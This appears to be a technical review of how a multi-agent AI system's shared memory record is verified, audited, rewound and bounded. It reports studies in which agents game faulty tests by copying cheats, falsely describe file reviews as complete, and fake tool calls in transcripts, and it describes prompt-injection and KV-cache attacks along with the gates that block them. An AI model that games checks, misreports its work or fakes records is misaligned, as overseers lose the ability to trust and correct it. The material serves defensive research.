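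The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the pattern applies to AgentFlow's record. Its verifier will probably detect an error such as "name 'isbn' is not defined" in the Result field, but if a search returns the wrong launch date for Sputnik 2, 3 December instead of 3 November, nothing in the entry looks wrong.

Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both groups recovered about equally well. An agent can therefore respond to a fault without mentioning it, which is another reason not to treat its written account as complete.

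### When the verifier reads what the planner read

A second check helps most when it draws on something the first did not. AgentFlow's verifier reads the same memory as the planner and, in the main experiments, runs on the same base model. If the false date is in the memory, the planner calculates 60 days from it and Python does the subtraction correctly. The verifier then finds that both dates are present and that the answer follows from them, even though the answer is wrong by a month.

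Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs they studied. The original error was a fabrication in 16 of these, a wrong decision in another 16, a garbled handoff between agents in six, a misread result in four and a faulty task description in two. A verifier that approved a made-up fact needed to look for its source. One that rederived a wrong decision from the same inputs needed different inputs, and one that approved a good solution to the wrong task needed the user's original request. AgentFlow gives its verifier that request, so it is better protected against approving a solution to the wrong task than against the other failures.

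*VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared memory directly. Its system edits 3D scenes by writing programs for the graphics software Blender. A generator proposes a program, the harness runs it to produce an image, and a verifier compares that image with a goal image and writes a critique. Normally, the generator sees its 24 most recent messages, while the verifier sees only the current comparison.

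Ma and colleagues changed one part of this arrangement at a time and ran each version on the same 280 tasks. The table shows two measures of how much the final image differs from the goal, and lower is better for both. One compares what the images depict, as judged by an image-recognition model, and the other compares their pixels.

| Version | Difference in content | Difference in pixels |
|---|---|---|
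| Normal | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Generator and verifier share one memory | 2.93 (+12.7%) | 1.23 (+23.7%) |
| No verifier | 2.77 (+6.6%) | 1.28 (+28.2%) |
| Generator sees only its last 3 messages | 3.86 (+48.5%) | 1.78 (+79.0%) |

With a shared memory, the system did about as badly as with no verifier. Ma and colleagues don't compare those two versions statistically, but the averages suggest that sharing memory removed most of the verifier's benefit. This may be because the verifier adopted the generator's assumptions, or because the extra text distracted either module. The experiment also measured image quality, not the accuracy of verdicts, and its shared memory was an unstructured transcript.

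Removing the generator's history did much more harm than sharing it. The planning module needs a record of previous attempts, but the checking module can apparently do better without it. This is an argument against giving every module the same record, as AgentFlow does with its planner and verifier.

The lesson applies only partly to AgentFlow. VETR's verifier can judge a single image against the goal, but AgentFlow's has to decide whether several results together answer a question, so it needs to see those results. It could do without the planner's sub-goals and its own earlier verdicts, which are most likely to carry over a mistaken assumption. Giving the verifier its own tool would help more, because it could then look up the launch date again in another source.

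### How an accepted error spreads

Once a wrong verdict is in the record, later modules may treat the error as settled. In Vaid's experiments with teams of 4 and 16 agents, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In separate tests, 7% of agents working alone without such a record cheated.

The file that connected these agents closely resembles a structured shared record. It had one entry per submission, with the work in one part and a verdict in another, and ordinary code filled it in. But agents had to choose to open the file, each entry came from another agent working on the same problem, and the verdict depended on a test rather than a model's opinion. In AgentFlow, by contrast, a single planner reads the results of its own earlier turns.

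Vaid tested a similar case by presenting the accepted cheat as the agent's own previous attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 repeated it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's, so an agent that reads its own history is also at risk.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. They cheated because their instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A false acceptance can therefore start with the rule for accepting work, before any verifier makes a mistake.

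Correctly marking a cheat as rejected didn't always stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would prevent this. A system with a separate full log could hide rejected entries from the planner without losing the evidence.

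Vaid tested whether a cheat would travel further in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and no submission had a label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The agents had no common record, so the cheat spread only between neighbors.

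The effect did not appear on the networks' second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

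Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid doesn't take this as a fixed ranking, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how readily an ordinary factual error would spread.

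### Checking statements against commands

An unreliable statement in a record can still be useful if the record also contains the means to check it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked agents' final reports against their tool calls on a large scale. They asked the agents to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. In 68% of runs, the agents skipped files they were supposed to review, a figure that Wang and colleagues also cite.

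Smyth and colleagues found the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the collection, and counted a file as read if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool result. This check does not require judging the agent's intentions. It is generous, because an agent could pass by seeing one line of a long file. All the files fitted into every model's context window, so lack of space did not prevent agents from reading them.

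In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agents left at least one file unread. A language model compared each report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the report falsely described the review as complete, and in another 213 it didn't mention the unread files. The other 152 reports described the review as partial. The reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and in more than half of them for each of the 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

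Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler file collections did not reliably produce false claims, and the rates would probably be lower in everyday work.

In a separate experiment with six models, agents that had to delegate work to sub-agents were more likely to read every file, but their reports were no more honest. When a review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. To check the reports, Smyth and colleagues had to collect the sub-agents' own logs, because the main agent's account of what its sub-agents did was also written by a model.

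The same comparison is possible with a record like AgentFlow's. Code can check a verdict that the system consulted two sources by counting the search commands, and a verdict that both dates are present by looking for them in the results. Wang and colleagues judged that a rule against storing any claim without a source would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 failed runs. A harness could enforce this rule by requiring each verdict to cite the entries it relies on, much as Sauron does when it verifies its claims against a log.

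In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those reports would look reasonable in a record, but anyone who read the commands that renamed the account and chose the recipient would see the mistake.

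No command can confirm that the planner chose a search because it distrusted its memory, and only a counterfactual test could make that explanation more or less credible. A verdict can match the results and still be false if the results are wrong, as with the launch date. In such cases, a checker has to consult another source.

The check also depends on the recorded commands and results being authentic. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into how supposedly isolated agents broke into systems at the software company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A harness that reconstructs commands from a model's text could store such a fake as a real call. To prevent this, the harness has to record the command and result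 when it runs the tool, somewhere the model can't write.

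## Can people correct or redirect a run through its record?

Li and colleagues say that AgentFlow's memory makes its behavior controllable. This could mean that a harness can limit what a module may write or do, that someone can edit or add entries to change what the models will read next, or that the harness can return the run to an earlier point and continue from there.

| Form of control | What AgentFlow has | What its published tests show |
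|---|---|---|
| Limiting what modules can do | A fixed list of tools, one tool per turn, a maximum number of turns | A turn that names no valid tool makes no call |
| Changing what the models read | A planner that learns about earlier turns only from the memory | Nothing, since nobody edits an entry |
| Returning to an earlier point | Entries in order, one per turn | Nothing, since no run restarts from an earlier turn |

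AgentFlow therefore demonstrates some limits and only asserts the rest. Even the ones it demonstrates are loose. The harness checks that a tool is on the list but apparently not that its arguments make sense, since the page-reading tool received a web address ending in the placeholder "your_video_id".

The design would suit the other two forms of control. Any edit to the memory always reaches the planner, although it may not change the planner's choice. A harness could restart at turn 4 with little more than the query and the first three entries, plus the initial analysis if the planner uses one. AgentFlow's tools only look things up or compute, so a restart would have almost nothing to undo. Researchers have built and tested all three forms of control in other systems.

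### Checking an action before it happens

The strictest limit is to give the model no power to act. In the software-development system in *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), an agent can only return a proposal, either a file change or a defect report. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code, checks the proposal against a schema and the rules for that type of task. If the proposal fails, the orchestrator logs a rejection. Otherwise, it changes the file, adds the events to an append-only log and recomputes the project's state from that log. No agent can reopen a finished task, so a defect found later gets a new task and the record of the first one stays unchanged.

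Two of the rules in the published schema are, in simplified form:

```
action:  "agent.result" or "issue.report"
path:    must begin with "src/" or ".roadmap/"
```

A program can apply such rules quickly and consistently, but they cover only the form of a proposal. A patch with a wrong formula passes if it has the right fields. The schema alone would also let an agent propose a change to its own history, because the path rule allows changes to files in the .roadmap folder and the log is one of them. The separate rules for each type of task have to prevent this.

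Dos Santos Filho tried the design on a landing page with nine tasks and a clinical dashboard with 50, of which the agents had finished 31. The orchestrator rejected nothing in either project. Current models can evidently keep to the format, but the check never had to stop a bad proposal, so these projects don't show how well it would work. The dashboard's log also has only five event types, none for rejections, so it is unclear whether a rejection would have appeared there.

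A gate can also go in front of an existing agent. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarizing customer feedback. Text hidden in the feedback leads the model to write a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. An ordinary logging tool can record this command only after the agent has attempted it.

AEGIS, which Nian and colleagues cite for its short delay, intercepts a tool call before it runs. It extracts all text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, and checks the call against the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or pauses the agent until a person decides. The reviewer sees the tool's name, the complete arguments and the risk signals. AEGIS also signs its records, which helps reveal later changes.

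In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues had put together from known techniques. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack. The delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for only 1% of calls. These results are weak evidence that AEGIS would block new attacks, because its patterns and the test set cover the same known categories. Yuan and colleagues warn that the rules may miss unfamiliar variants. AEGIS also cannot block calls that the agent makes outside the instrumented client.

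A stricter gate can block more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tests one gate at two settings on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions. The default setting blocked 277 attacks and no legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks, but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The three attacks that passed the default setting were ambiguous, such as deleting a temporary file. A user who had to approve a third of an agent's ordinary actions would probably soon stop reading the requests.

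*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for coding agents that leaves more of this choice to the user. The toolkit checks each call's arguments against a schema and rates the call's risk as low, medium, high or unknown. If the policy requires approval, the agent waits until the user approves or rejects the call. A rejection stops the call, and the toolkit stores it as an event that the model can read. The model may then try something safer.

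None of these gates would catch a false launch date for Sputnik 2, because the search that returned it was harmless and had the right form, so someone has to correct the entry.

### Editing a message and restarting

The most direct evidence on people correcting a run through its record comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). It introduces AGDebugger, a tool that saves the state of every agent in a team before each message. A user can open an old message, rewrite it and restart the team from there. The tool keeps the original conversation and starts a new one that shares the messages before the edit.

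Fourteen people at Microsoft used AGDebugger on two failed runs by Magentic-One, the hand-designed agent team that also produced some of the Who&When logs. In one run, the agents had to find how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that season. They exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer.

Six of the participants looked for errors, once with the full tool and once with a version that didn't allow editing. They described the errors equally well with both versions. With the full tool, they read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before changing anything.

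The other eight participants received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the correct answer. They made 24 edits, and two succeeded. Fourteen edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. The rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Participants rated the ability to reset and edit messages 4.9 out of 5.

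Two out of eight is a modest result, and no comparison group restarted the runs without editing them. But the agents consistently failed these two tasks on their own, so the edits probably caused both successes. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had any effect. After several attempts, one of them added an instruction in capital letters not to summarize the whole page. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit may have little influence because the model also reads all the earlier messages. Participants also needed to know how each agent worked. The web agent could carry out only one step per instruction, so a reasonable request to visit three websites failed.

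*AgentStepper* also describes live editing of prompts and tool calls. Adding its debugger to an existing coding agent required changing only 39 to 42 lines of code. But its user study measured how well people understood runs and found bugs, so it provides no evidence on whether their edits could redirect an agent.

Correcting one entry in a record like AgentFlow's can also leave later entries wrong. If someone corrects the false Sputnik date in the first entry, the second still contains the 60-day gap calculated from it and a verdict approving that gap. The planner would then read a record that contradicts itself. The person has to find and fix every entry that relied on the false date, or restart the run from the end of turn 1.

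### How often an edit helps

Programs can try many more edits than people can. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repair failed runs. A model splits the log wherever the agents made a new plan and guesses which step went wrong in each part. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step, and the harness restores the run to that point and lets the agents continue. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. With a second framework, it did so for 49% of failed attempts at mathematics problems.

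The same procedure tests a diagnosis. The guess about the faulty step gains support if the run succeeds after the edit, and loses support if the run fails even though the agents followed the edit. DoVer could confirm or refute 30% to 60% of its guesses. Such tests are useful because human labels are often disputable. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and found the label uncertain in 14. However, a successful restart supports the guess only if restarts without the edit usually fail.

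An edit can also spoil a run that was going well. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this on 1,864 runs by agents based on the open models Gemma and Qwen. For every step of a run except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, inserted a message of advice and let the agent finish. The advice came from the agent's own reflection, a critic, a stronger model or notes on past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

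On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, some previously successful runs failed when the agent received advice at a random step, whichever source the advice came from. With the most harmful source, this happened about 14% of the time for Gemma and 32% for Qwen. Chance may explain some of these failures, because a run that succeeded once can fail on a second attempt even without advice.

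Choosing the step at which to give advice was harder than detecting that a run was failing. Measures of the model's uncertainty distinguished failing runs from successful ones fairly well, but their ranking of steps within a failed run was almost unrelated to how much advice helped at each step. The best step also differed across the four sources of advice.

Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. The monitor raised scores in all 12 of their settings, by an average of 7.8 points. So an added message can usefully redirect an agent if something restricts when it is added. All the advice in this experiment came from models. A person who knows that a date is false should do better, but one who only suspects a problem would also have to decide where to intervene.

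### Rebuilding a run from its log

To restart from an earlier turn, a harness needs the system's state at that turn. One way to recover it is event sourcing, an established technique in data systems. The append-only log is the only authoritative record, and the program computes the current state from it:

```
state after event k = update(state after event k − 1, event k)
```

AgentFlow's deterministic memory update has much the same form. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies the idea to an entire run in a system called ActiveGraph. Every goal, model call, tool result and rule change is an event. Each event records the component or user that produced it and, where there is one, the event that caused it. Pieces of code called behaviors react to changes in the state and add new events. To return to event 40, the system starts from an empty state and applies the first 40 events.

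Models complicate replay because the same prompt can produce different replies. ActiveGraph therefore stores each reply under a hash of the complete request, including the messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. During a replay, it hashes each request again and, if the hash matches a stored one, returns the stored reply instead of calling the model.

Replay has two modes. In permissive mode, a request without a match goes to the model, and the new reply becomes an event in the new run. A developer who has edited a prompt would use this mode. In strict mode, all the behaviors run again, and the system compares each event they produce with the recorded one, stopping with an error at the first difference. This exposes code that depends on something outside the log, such as the computer's clock.

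A fork copies the events up to a chosen point and then continues as a separate run. If a user forks a 200-step run to change one setting at step 150, the system rebuilds the first 149 steps from stored replies, and the user pays for model calls only from step 150 onward. ActiveGraph can then list the differences between the final states of the two runs.

Nakajima demonstrates ActiveGraph with an example that researches three companies for an investor. It involves 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Every model reply and tool result comes from a recording, and the log is identical each time. This shows that replay works when all the replies are available. Nakajima reports no gain in task accuracy from ActiveGraph, and the example doesn't test whether forks help people find or fix mistakes.

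Rebuilding state this way is fast for runs of ordinary length. The OpenHands toolkit also keeps an event log and uses it to resume a run after a pause or a crash. On 433 recorded coding runs, a full replay took a median of 4.1 milliseconds. The longest run, which had 358 events, took 18.9 milliseconds. ActiveGraph can't yet start a replay from a saved point partway through a run, so it would have to replay a run of a million events in full.

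### Replaying a run and re-running it

A replay from stored model replies reconstructs what the system did. Re-running the model produces a new reply that may differ from the original even if nothing else has changed. A successful strict replay therefore shows that the surrounding code is reproducible, but not that the model would make the same choices again.

If a user forks the Sputnik run after turn 1 and corrects the false date, the planner's request at turn 2 will contain a different memory. No stored reply will match that request, so the model will have to generate a new one. If the final answer changes from 60 days to 30, the user can safely attribute the change to the correction, because the new answer follows from the new date.

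Most edits have less predictable effects. If someone rewords a sub-goal and the fork succeeds, the run might have succeeded anyway, since even unedited runs of the same task often end differently. A single fork shows only one possible outcome, although Nakajima presents forks as a way to find out what would have happened if the user had acted differently. To tell whether the edit helped, the user needs to compare several forks with the edit to several without it. ActiveGraph reduces the computation this takes, because all the forks can share the stored beginning.

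### Rewinding the model's memory, the files, or both

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewind both the text an agent has read and the changes it has made to files. The harness computes what the model will see from an append-only log. To rewind an agent, the harness adds a marker to the log. The model then no longer sees the turns after the chosen point, but an investigator can still read them. The harness also uses a journal of edits to restore the files that the agent changed in those turns.

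L3M can also fork an agent from any point in another agent's log. The new agent inherits the transcript up to that point, but its permissions can't exceed those of the original agent. Otherwise, the fork could do what the original was forbidden to do.

*Planarian* (2026) rolls back the environment, such as the files and installed software, but leaves the agent's context unchanged, so the agent still knows about its failed attempts.

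The better choice probably depends on the kind of mistake. In the VETR experiments on 3D scenes, removing most of the generator's history made its results much worse, so knowing about failed attempts can help. But in Vaid's experiments, agents often copied a cheat from the record even when an entry marked it as rejected. A user who wants to remove a false fact or a hidden instruction has to stop the model from reading it, and restoring the files would not do that.

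L3M also uses reversibility to decide when to ask for approval. An agent can act without approval if the harness can undo the action or the agent's permissions already limit its effects. A second model reviews other risky actions and discusses them with the agent. If they find no safer way to do the work, a person decides whether to allow the action.

### What a rewind leaves behind

Rewinding a run can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. L3M can restore a file, but it can't take back a web request or code that an agent has pushed to an outside server. When ActiveGraph replays a tool call, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action, so the replay doesn't send a second email. If a user forks the run before the email step and the new branch reaches that step again, the tool will probably send another.

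Parts of the agent's environment are also hard to restore. AGDebugger restores a browser's address and scroll position, but not the state of the page's scripts or the website's data. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent will look at the page again before it continues.

One precaution is to delay outside actions. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which the harness held such actions in a buffer and checked them before carrying them out, which reduced irreversible mistakes. They also list what a complete rollback must clean up inside the system. The harness must remove the abandoned turns from the prompt and the session history, or mark them so that nothing reloads them. It must undo any notes that the abandoned branch saved to persistent memory. It must also deal with any trace of the deleted text on the model's server.

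Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, studied this last problem. When a model reads a prompt, the server can save the intermediate results, called the key/value cache, so that the next request in the same session processes only the new text. If an application rejects a branch and deletes it from the transcript but continues the session, the saved results still reflect the deleted text and can influence the model's next reply.

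In Zhang and Yang's main test, an agent had to deliver a sensitive document to an approved recipient, a finance desk, but a rejected branch had named an attacker's address instead. They gave the model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The test covered 63 cases, combining seven open models, three ways of introducing the address and three strengths of wording.

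The document went to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Replacing only the attacker's address in the rejected branch with neutral words of the same length removed the effect in all 25 cases, so the deleted content itself had changed the decision. A plain mention of the recipient, without an order, was enough to change the decision in 7 of 21 cases.

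Two models failed in all nine of their cases, one failed in six cases, one failed in a single case, and three never failed. The largest had 36 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the biggest commercial models. The failure would be very hard to find afterwards, because neither the cleaned transcript nor the text of the final request contains the address. The rollback function in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, didn't remove it either.

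The problem arises only if the application or server keeps a session's cache after the rejection. Many servers instead reuse saved results only where they match the text of the new request, and these are safe because the new request no longer contains the deleted passage. Zhang and Yang couldn't establish how hosted services manage their hidden caches. Developers can fix the problem by rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript, cutting it back to the point before the rejected branch, or restoring an earlier copy. AgentFlow's harness builds the planner's prompt from the record at every turn, so the text of a deleted false entry would persist only if the server continued an old session.

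## How fast does the record grow, and what keeps it bounded?

AgentFlow's planner reads the whole record, so its prompt grows each turn by the length of the new entry.

### One more entry at every turn

Suppose the query has q tokens and every entry has c tokens. Before turn t, the record holds t − 1 entries. Leaving out fixed instructions and tool descriptions, the planner reads:

```
At turn t:              q + c(t − 1)
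In total over T turns:  Tq + cT(T − 1)/2
```

The total grows with the square of the number of turns because the planner rereads every old entry at each later turn.

If the query has 100 tokens and each turn adds a 500-token entry, the planner's prompt on turn 10 has 4,600 tokens, and the planner has read 23,500 tokens in total. On turn 100, the prompt has 49,600 tokens and the total is 2,485,000. With ten times as many turns, the planner reads about 106 times as much text.

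The verifier also reads the record, including the new result, so its prompt at turn t has about q + ct tokens. This is a slight overestimate because the newest entry has no verdict yet. The generator reads q + cT tokens once, at the end. The executor never receives the record, so its prompt doesn't grow with it.

| Tokens read by | 10 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 23,500 | 2,485,000 |
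| Verifier | 28,500 | 2,535,000 |
| Generator | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| All three | 57,100 | 5,070,100 |

Giving the verifier the full record roughly doubles the number of tokens read. Fixed instructions, such as tool descriptions, add the same amount at every turn. If they came to 2,000 tokens, they would add 20,000 to the planner's total over 10 turns, nearly as much as the 22,500 from rereading entries. Over 100 turns they would add 200,000, compared with 2,475,000 from entries. So in a short run, a developer can save about as much by trimming tool descriptions as by trimming the record.

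A free transcript follows the same formula with larger entries. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes this growth in ReAct, a common design in which one model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation and receives the full history each time. If a transcript adds 2,000 tokens a turn because it keeps the model's deliberation and the raw tool output, the total over 100 turns is 9,910,000 tokens, about four times the structured record's total. Both totals grow with the square of the number of turns. The structured record would fill a 1-million-token window after about 2,000 turns, and the transcript would fill it after about 500.

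Entries of a few hundred tokens are realistic. The coding model that averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem would need to add no more than about 680 new tokens a turn to reach that total, if the total includes the text it rereads each turn.

### What bounds AgentFlow's record

Stacking the important information from each step does not by itself limit how large the context grows, although Li and colleagues attribute "bounded context growth" to it. The harness stores tool results directly in the Result field, and the planner has "access to the full memory context" at each turn, so old entries never drop out of the prompt.

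Only the limit on turns bounds AgentFlow's record. That limit was 3 in training and 10 in the tests, so the planner never reads more than nine earlier entries. A raw transcript that stopped after ten turns would be bounded in the same way. AgentFlow doesn't have bounded context in the sense of a prompt that stays under some limit however long the run takes.

Other features, such as discarded justifications and tools that return summaries, only make the entries smaller. Python Coder's output is less predictable, because a program can print any amount of text and the rules for filling the memory mention no maximum length. Training shortened the planner's replies after an initial rise, which saves time. It hardly affects the record, because the harness keeps only the sub-goal and the tool's name from each reply.

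Most runs ended well before the limit. The table shows the average number of turns that AgentFlow used on four benchmarks as Li and colleagues raised the limit.

| Benchmark | Limit 3 | Limit 5 | Limit 7 | Limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 2.43 | 3.46 | 4.28 | 5.42 |
| 2Wiki | 2.22 | 3.18 | 3.81 | 4.44 |
| Game of 24 | 1.63 | 2.12 | 2.36 | 2.67 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.86 | 1.90 |

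At the example's token counts, the planner's last prompt on GAIA would average about 2,300 tokens even at the highest limit, so the record's growth hardly matters in these tests.

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks when the limit went from 3 to 10 turns, and it was highest at 10, the longest limit tested. Li and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon helps "without causing degenerate loops", but an average can hide loops in individual runs. In the check-digit run from their slides, six of the eight entries available to the planner at step 9 recorded practically the same failure, so the record had grown without gaining much information. That run used the untrained planner, and training may have made such loops rarer.

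Extra turns help only if the planner can change course. Afoud and Wu cite research in which agents committed early to an unproductive approach and still failed when given a larger budget. In their own pilot, an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions that each required four linked lookups. Two versions without verification got 0 out of 10 right, and every run continued until it reached a step limit or the provider's token limit. A version with verification and no planner got 8 out of 10 right and declined to answer the other two.

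The pilot is small, with 47 runs on five questions. It also tested the checks together with other controls, such as a limit on how much of a tool result enters the transcript, so it is unclear which of them helped. Still, a verifier that can end a hopeless run also stops its context from growing, whereas AgentFlow's verifier can only declare success or request another turn.

### A fresh context for each subtask

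A stronger bound requires leaving part of the history out of the prompt. VReAct, which Afoud and Wu proposed in September 2026, would start every subtask with a new prompt. The executor would receive the subtask's objective, the conditions its output must meet, and notes on its own earlier failures. It would not receive the user's original request, the overall plan or any earlier transcript.

The history would go into two stores that ordinary code controls. One is an append-only ledger of accepted results, with pointers to the evidence. The other is an index of failures, sorted by component and by the condition the work failed to meet. Only a verifier's decision could add to either store. When retrying, an executor would read a line, for example that a check had rejected its output twice for the same missing field, instead of rereading both attempts.

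The size of the largest subtask would then limit the executor's prompt. Suppose a run of 100 turns consists of ten subtasks of ten turns each. With the same numbers as before, the longest prompt has 4,600 tokens instead of 49,600, and the total falls from 2,485,000 to 235,000. The reduction would be somewhat smaller if some subtasks need results from earlier ones, as they do in practice.

The record of a single subtask can still grow long if the subtask takes many turns. VReAct therefore limits the number of rejections at each level of the task. When a level reaches its limit, the agent declines to answer and names the level that failed. A more serious risk is that an isolated executor can't notice when the plan has given it the wrong input. Afoud and Wu think most failures in long tasks begin with how the task is divided into subtasks, and their design includes a separate verifier that checks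 whether the parts fit together.

The pilot used an ordinary transcript with shortened tool results instead of the new memory, and it did not implement that verifier, so the bound on the record's growth is only an expectation. Adding a planner to the verified agent made its results worse, which is a concern for a design that depends on dividing the task well.

AgentFlow's executor already starts each turn with a fresh context. To isolate the planner and verifier too, the harness would have to select the earlier results each one needs.

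### An index that points to the details

Another option is to keep the details outside the prompt and let the model look them up. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise its own tools and methods while it works on a task. Its plan is a compact index linked to detailed records of objectives, acceptance criteria, dependencies and decisions. The harness includes the latest index in the model's input, and the agent retrieves the detailed records when it needs them.

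Suppose AgentFlow's planner read an index with one 20-token line per turn and could open three full entries. At turn 100 it would read 100 + 99 × 20 + 3 × 500 = 3,580 tokens, compared with 49,600 for the full record. The index would still grow with every turn, but 25 times more slowly than the full record. AgentEvolver's index probably grows even more slowly, because it lists objectives and decisions rather than individual turns.

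AgentEvolver also shortens older parts of the conversation. It archives the originals and restores the original history if the proposed summary would not make the complete request smaller. The agent can also combine several tool calls in one program and return only selected results, so intermediate values never enter the prompt. A separate trace stores each request as the model received it, along with the actions and observations. An investigator could use it to see which details were in the agent's prompt at a given step.

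The main risk is that the agent won't open an entry it needs. If the index lists "launch dates found", the planner may calculate the gap from a copied value without opening the entry that shows where the date came from. A planner that reads the full record has that entry in its prompt, although it may still overlook it.

The available results don't show how well the index works. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentEvolver solved 82.08% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro Public, a set of software-engineering problems, when it could revise its own components, and 79.07% when it couldn't. This comparison measures the effect of those revisions, not how much context the index saves.

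### A fixed set of fields

A system can also replace the history in the prompt with a description of the current state. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate desktop programs. The state contains the requirements of the current sub-goal, useful values such as file paths and web addresses, and the evidence the verifier has collected. Each requirement is marked pending, verified or invalidated. The planner and the module that carries out actions can propose progress, but only a decision by the verifier can change the state.

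In the Sputnik example, "find both launch dates" would start as a pending requirement. After a successful search, the verifier would mark it verified, save the two dates as values and store the supporting evidence. A failed search would leave the requirement pending. Seven nearly identical errors would therefore add little to the state, but they would add seven entries to AgentFlow's record.

The state has a fixed number of fields, but its definition sets no maximum size in tokens. A task that involves 200 files may require 200 paths, and each verified requirement can add evidence. The state should grow with the number of useful findings instead of the number of turns. That should slow its growth considerably in a run full of failed attempts, but it makes little difference if every turn finds something new.

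Wu and colleagues tested StructAgent on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in real desktop programs, with up to 100 steps per task. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of the model alone and the best of three other agent frameworks they ran on the same models.

| System | Qwen3.5-9B, all tasks | Qwen3.5-9B, several programs | Qwen3.5-27B, all tasks | Qwen3.5-27B, several programs |
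|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.0 | 17.7 | 31.6 | 18.3 |
| Best other framework | 43.3 | 32.6 | 60.2 | 54.0 |
| StructAgent | 46.9 | 27.5 | 62.2 | 44.5 |

StructAgent leads slightly overall but is clearly behind on tasks that involve several programs. Its strongest results are in office programs, where the verifier can check a document or spreadsheet directly. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of planning across programs with smaller models. The compact state may also omit details that matter in the next program, but no comparison separates these explanations.

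With a stronger model, MiniMax-M3, StructAgent raised overall success from 75.2% to 78.9%, and success on tasks with several programs from 61.6% to 69.7%. These results show that an agent can work well from a compact state, but it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the compact state because StructAgent also adds a verifier, tools and ways to recover from failures.

### Reusing computation

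Even when a model must reread old entries, the server may not have to process them again, because it can reuse the key/value cache for the opening part of the new prompt that matches the old one. Reuse ends at the first difference, because the cached results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

An append-only record suits this method. In the 100-turn example, the server would process each of the planner's tokens once, for a total of 49,600 instead of 2,485,000. Long prompts still take computation and memory, because the model relates every new token to all the earlier ones and the server has to keep the saved results available.

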